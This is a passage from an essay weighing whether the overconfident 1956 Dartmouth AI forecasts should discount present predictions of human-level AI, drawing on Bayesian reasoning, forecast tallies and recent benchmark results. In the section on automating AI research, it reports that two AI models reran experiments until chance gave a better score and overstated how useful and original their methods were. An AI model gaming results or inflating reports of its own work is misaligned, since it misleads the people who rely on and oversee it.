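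On 1 January 2018 he also published dated predictions of his own about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and space travel, and he has scored them every January since. Many readers had thought him very pessimistic, but after eight years he judged that he had been slightly too optimistic overall. He correctly predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, but did not foresee that it would be large language models.

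This gives Brooks the feedback that most AI forecasters lack. The weakness is that he grades his own predictions. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess Kurzweil's old predictions, the predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

Elsewhere Brooks cites Amara's law, the observation that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. People who use Dartmouth as a warning usually mention only the short-run overestimate.

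Dartmouth College did not mention the warning when it announced its seventieth-anniversary conference, *"What Must Remain Human?"*, scheduled for 29 to 31 October 2026. The conference page presents the 1956 project as the launch of a field, then turns to what people must do now that AI exists.

### How far a poor record should move an estimate

Suppose the track-record argument is right and experts have often been confident for no good reason. With some numbers, one can calculate how much less likely that makes human-level AI in the near future by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The numbers here are only illustrative.

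Take a person who starts with a 20% chance that human-level AI is near, say within ten years, and then learns that the experts are confident that it is. Imagine 1,000 possible worlds. Human-level AI is near in 200 of them, and experts are confident in 90% of those, or 180. What matters next is how often experts are confident in the 800 worlds where it is not near. If that false-alarm rate is *f*, the revised probability is

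0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × *f*).

| False-alarm rate | Worlds with confident experts, AI near | Worlds with confident experts, AI not near | Revised chance that AI is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 60% | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| 90% | 180 | 720 | 20% |
| 100% | 180 | 800 | 18% |

If experts are rarely confident when human-level AI is not near, their confidence is strong evidence that it is near and raises the chance from 20% to 69%. If this false-alarm rate is 60%, their confidence raises the chance only to 27%. At 90% it has no effect, because experts are then equally likely to be confident whether or not human-level AI is near. Even at 100%, the chance falls only to 18%.

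A poor record can therefore cancel most or all of what the experts' confidence added to an estimate, but it can hardly push the estimate below where it started. Someone who had gone up to 69% because the experts were confident should lower that estimate considerably, while someone who gave the experts' confidence no weight has almost nothing to revise.

The right false-alarm rate depends on whose confidence one means. It was clearly high for the boldest public forecasters of the 1960s but probably lower for the field as a whole, since most of the researchers Michie surveyed in 1972 thought human-level AI was more than twenty years away.

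The early-success argument works the same way, except that the evidence is an impressive program instead of confident experts. If such programs appear about as often when human-level AI is distant as when it is near, seeing one should barely change an estimate of how near it is.

A sceptic who wants to lower an estimate from 20% to 5% needs evidence other than the record of past forecasts. Slow progress since 1956 may be a reason to start below 20%, but it would be just as good a reason if nobody had ever made a forecast. Evidence that programs lack a particular ability, and that nobody knows how to give it to them, would also count. Dreyfus tried to provide such evidence in 1965, which required him to examine the programs as well as what had been promised for them.

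## The case that the warning is misapplied to present forecasts

People who cite Dartmouth as a warning assume that today's forecasters are enough like the founders to be making the same mistake. This is open to doubt because the record of past mistakes is small, a new forecast may rest on a different argument, and forecasters now have fast computers and years of measurements. Many forecasts from 2024 and 2025 also predicted slower progress than occurred, the opposite of the founders' error.

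### A small record

Muehlhauser had encountered the argument that because people have repeatedly over-hyped AI, today's projections are probably too optimistic as well. He sorted 65 individual forecasts of human-level AI and found that only five came from the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

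The collection may also be a biased sample, because most of the forecasts were easy for the searchers to find. The searchers were contractors working with MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, was one of the 1990s futurists, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website the institute had created. Muehlhauser suspected that searchers with friends in machine learning would have found quite different forecasts, and he advised against drawing strong conclusions from the patterns in this collection.

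After about 1973, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, and Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey on human-level AI between 1972 and 2005. The supposed long series of failed forecasts therefore contains only one clear episode in which leading AI scientists forecast human-level AI and were wrong, and it ended about fifty years ago.

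Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating a success rate from very few cases, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Someone who starts with no idea how often such forecasts succeed, and then sees *s* successes in *n* forecasts, should put the chance that the next one succeeds at

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

If all five early forecasts failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/7, or 14%, by Laplace's rule of succession. But several of the early forecasters knew each other and shared ideas, for instance about chess, so their forecasts probably failed for some of the same reasons. If the five count as a single failure, the chance is 1/3. Neither figure is very reliable, but the warning is clearly much weaker if the failures were not independent.

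A defender of the warning can reply that a small record with no successes gives little reason to trust the next forecast. The defender can also widen the reference class to ambitious research projects in general, which supplies plenty of cases, though most have much less in common with AI. And the expertise argument needs only one good case, because one group of capable people getting it badly wrong is enough to show that this can happen.

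### Arguing from other people's mistakes

Showing that capable people can be wrong does little to show that present forecasts are wrong, however. Scott Alexander explained why in a 2024 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, though he was writing about whether AI is dangerous, not when it will arrive. People kept telling him that AI would be harmless because somebody had once worried about overpopulation, global cooling or coffee and nothing had happened. He compared this to arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

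Since intelligent people made the argument, Alexander looked for a better argument behind it. They may have meant that most technologies turn out fine, but overpopulation isn't a technology. Or they may have meant that prophecies of the end of the world always fail, but most of their examples were predictions of lesser disasters, and predictions of mass death have sometimes come true.

Alexander then noticed that he had once liked an argument of the same form. The AI researcher Stuart Russell tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had taken this as a useful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. So he asked what, if anything, such a story could prove, and considered three possibilities.

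Dartmouth might serve as an existence proof that an expert can be sure and wrong, and that today's forecasters could be wrong too. This refutes only people who are completely certain, and few are. It doesn't even follow that forecasters should be humbler, since nobody has to become less confident of losing the lottery after hearing about someone who won. Likewise, Dartmouth is a good answer to a forecaster who is certain that human-level AI will arrive by 2030, but it gives a forecaster who puts the chance at 40% almost no reason to change that estimate.

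The story might instead be meant to remind listeners of the many similar cases they already know, in which people panicked about harmless things. But listeners also know of cases in which people worried too little, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. The reminder is useful only if someone shows which mistake is more common. Alexander thought that nobody had done this and that it might be impossible.

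Finally, the story might be one piece of weak evidence among many. His example was someone who argues that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. If that person was searching for facts in Russia's favour, the tanks are evidence only that Russia is ahead in at least one respect out of perhaps a hundred, which anyone could have guessed. If the person came across the fact by chance, it is slightly stronger evidence. Dartmouth is weak evidence by this standard, because nobody came across it by chance. It is famous as the founding event of the field, and sceptics pick it out because the hopes were high and the results modest.

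The best reply is that Dartmouth is a much better example than coffee. The founders worked in the same field as today's forecasters, towards the same goal, and they also had to judge how hard the unsolved problems were. People take the outside view because they don't trust their own judgement of a clever new argument, so telling them that the argument is new won't persuade them. They need to hear that it differs from the old one in whatever made the old one fail.

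### Computers and measured trends

Computing power is the obvious candidate for what has changed since 1956. The IBM 701 had only about nine kilobytes of memory, yet the founders thought programs were a bigger obstacle than hardware. By 1963 Shannon was more cautious. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he noted that researchers could simulate at most a few thousand nerve cells, while the brain had some ten billion (the modern figure is 86 billion). He added that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them.

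If the early forecasts failed because the computers were far too small, their failure is weak evidence about present forecasts. But Shannon's second point makes this explanation incomplete, because he thought the founders also didn't know what to do with larger machines.

The founders also had no series of AI results to extrapolate from in 1955, so they had to go by how difficult the problems looked. The few people who published forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, Hans Moravec and David Waltz, instead projected when growing computer power would match their estimates of the brain's.

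Forecasters now do something similar with test results. The research organisation METR, for example, times skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below a set level, such as 80%. This length is the model's time horizon. If it keeps doubling at regular intervals, a forecaster can work out when it will reach a day or a month.

This is an improvement on 1955, but trends don't always continue. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), even they expect growth in training compute and human research labour to slow.

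Tests can also mislead, because models do better on them than in real work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons for this. Designers often choose a test's difficulty to separate new models from old ones, not to compare models with people. They also often use only tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train a model to do well on the test.

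Dreyfus's tree climber could also have drawn a rising line by climbing a taller tree every year. A measured trend shows how fast something is improving. To use it to predict when human-level AI will arrive, a forecaster must still assume that this improvement leads to human-level AI, and that assumption can repeat the first-step fallacy.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Whatever the tests measure, most forecasters have recently expected too little of them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. They included superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events), AI experts, the leaders of AI companies, the general public and Todd himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow.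 His main examples are these:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
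| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about both test scores. He gives two main reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and since he couldn't tell whether this would last, he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, when a score doubles steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. Shannon warned of this mistake in 1963, writing that people extrapolate along a straight line although technology tends to grow exponentially.

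Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. Expectations were still modest a year later, when the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, though the page had only 17 participants and its question also requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result.

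According to Todd, AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, it came about 28 years before the median date in the survey. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few who predicted such progress. When he did so in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

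This seriously weakens the track-record argument. Applying a standard discount for optimism to the researchers' forecasts would have moved 2054 even later, which was the wrong direction.

However, the errors went in both directions. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd puts actual progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their predictions for 2025 and put it at about 65%, which they raised to about 75% in July 2026. At 65%, the scenario's final stage would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for the slowdowns they expect. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

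Company leaders were also too optimistic, though Todd says only a little. Things they expected within six months took six to 18 months. But their forecasts covered short periods, so the errors had to be short too. Taking 18 months instead of six is a threefold error, not much better than Simon's fourfold error about chess, which took forty years instead of ten. Company leaders are also the forecasters most like Simon and Minsky, since they speak publicly about work they lead.

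AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tally of the most publicized predictions, is harsher. Of its five settled forecasts, only the one about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five highly publicized forecasts are a poor sample, and the grader is anonymous, but the results suggest that there are still forecasters like those who gave Dartmouth its reputation.

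Todd's review has its own weakness because he chose which questions to discuss and graded his own forecasts, some of which he had not made formally. He does at least report his misses. Of the five formal forecasts he discusses, three gave a range that included the outcome and two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that provides an independent check. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people predicted AI test scores for 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about 13 too low on a test of simple computer use. So "almost everyone underestimated it" is a little too strong. Some forecasters got 2025 roughly right,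 though the median forecast was too low when it missed badly.

### Tests and open-ended work

Sceptics in late 2026 could grant all of this and still doubt that human-level AI is near. In FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, as in a mathematical proof, it is fairly clear whether an answer is right, but that isn't true of much intellectual work.

In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026) reported a test that comes closer to such work. The research group Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI judged the results against a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it.

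On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that, and even this smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both overstated in their reports how useful and original their methods were. Two newer models, which had probably been trained on the paper, still failed to fully match the paper's result.

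The test covers only one technique, and many human researchers would also fail to invent a method as good as a successful published one. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where answers are easy to check, and on open-ended ones. When agents built on leading models wrote AI research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The three still call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society will come only as fast as people and organisations change. This fits one forecast that Todd and most others got right,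 that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

The distinction between verifiable and open-ended tasks is helpful, but one limit that people expected it to place on AI has already failed to appear. Todd had thought there might be a wide gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and having new insights. In mathematics the gap turned out to be small. Even a new proof is checkable, as sceptics can point out, but few of them had predicted that AI's checkable work would so soon include hundreds of important open problems.

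AI is also improving at less tidy work, though from a lower level. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate on complete freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Hong and colleagues found that the best models averaged 65% on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, and found that none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

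How close human-level AI is therefore depends partly on how it is defined. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. By that definition, he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, with important gaps. He notes that the definition leaves out most actual jobs, because they involve more than using a computer. Someone with a stricter definition could agree with him about every test result and still expect AGI to arrive much later.

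Suppose METR's time horizon passes three hours in April 2026 and six in December, as Todd expects, and goes on doubling every eight months. If human-level AI requires a horizon of one working week, or 40 hours, that would take 2.7 more doublings, or nearly two years. If it requires a working year of 2,000 hours, that would take 8.4 doublings, or more than five and a half years. Two forecasters who agree about the trend, and are right about it, could therefore still differ by almost four years on when human-level AI will arrive. The gap would be wider if the doublings slowed down, or if one of them thought that human-level AI needs some ability that the tasks don't test.

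A good record of predicting next year's test scores is evidence that a forecaster understands the trend, but it is much weaker evidence that the forecaster knows how far the trend has to go.
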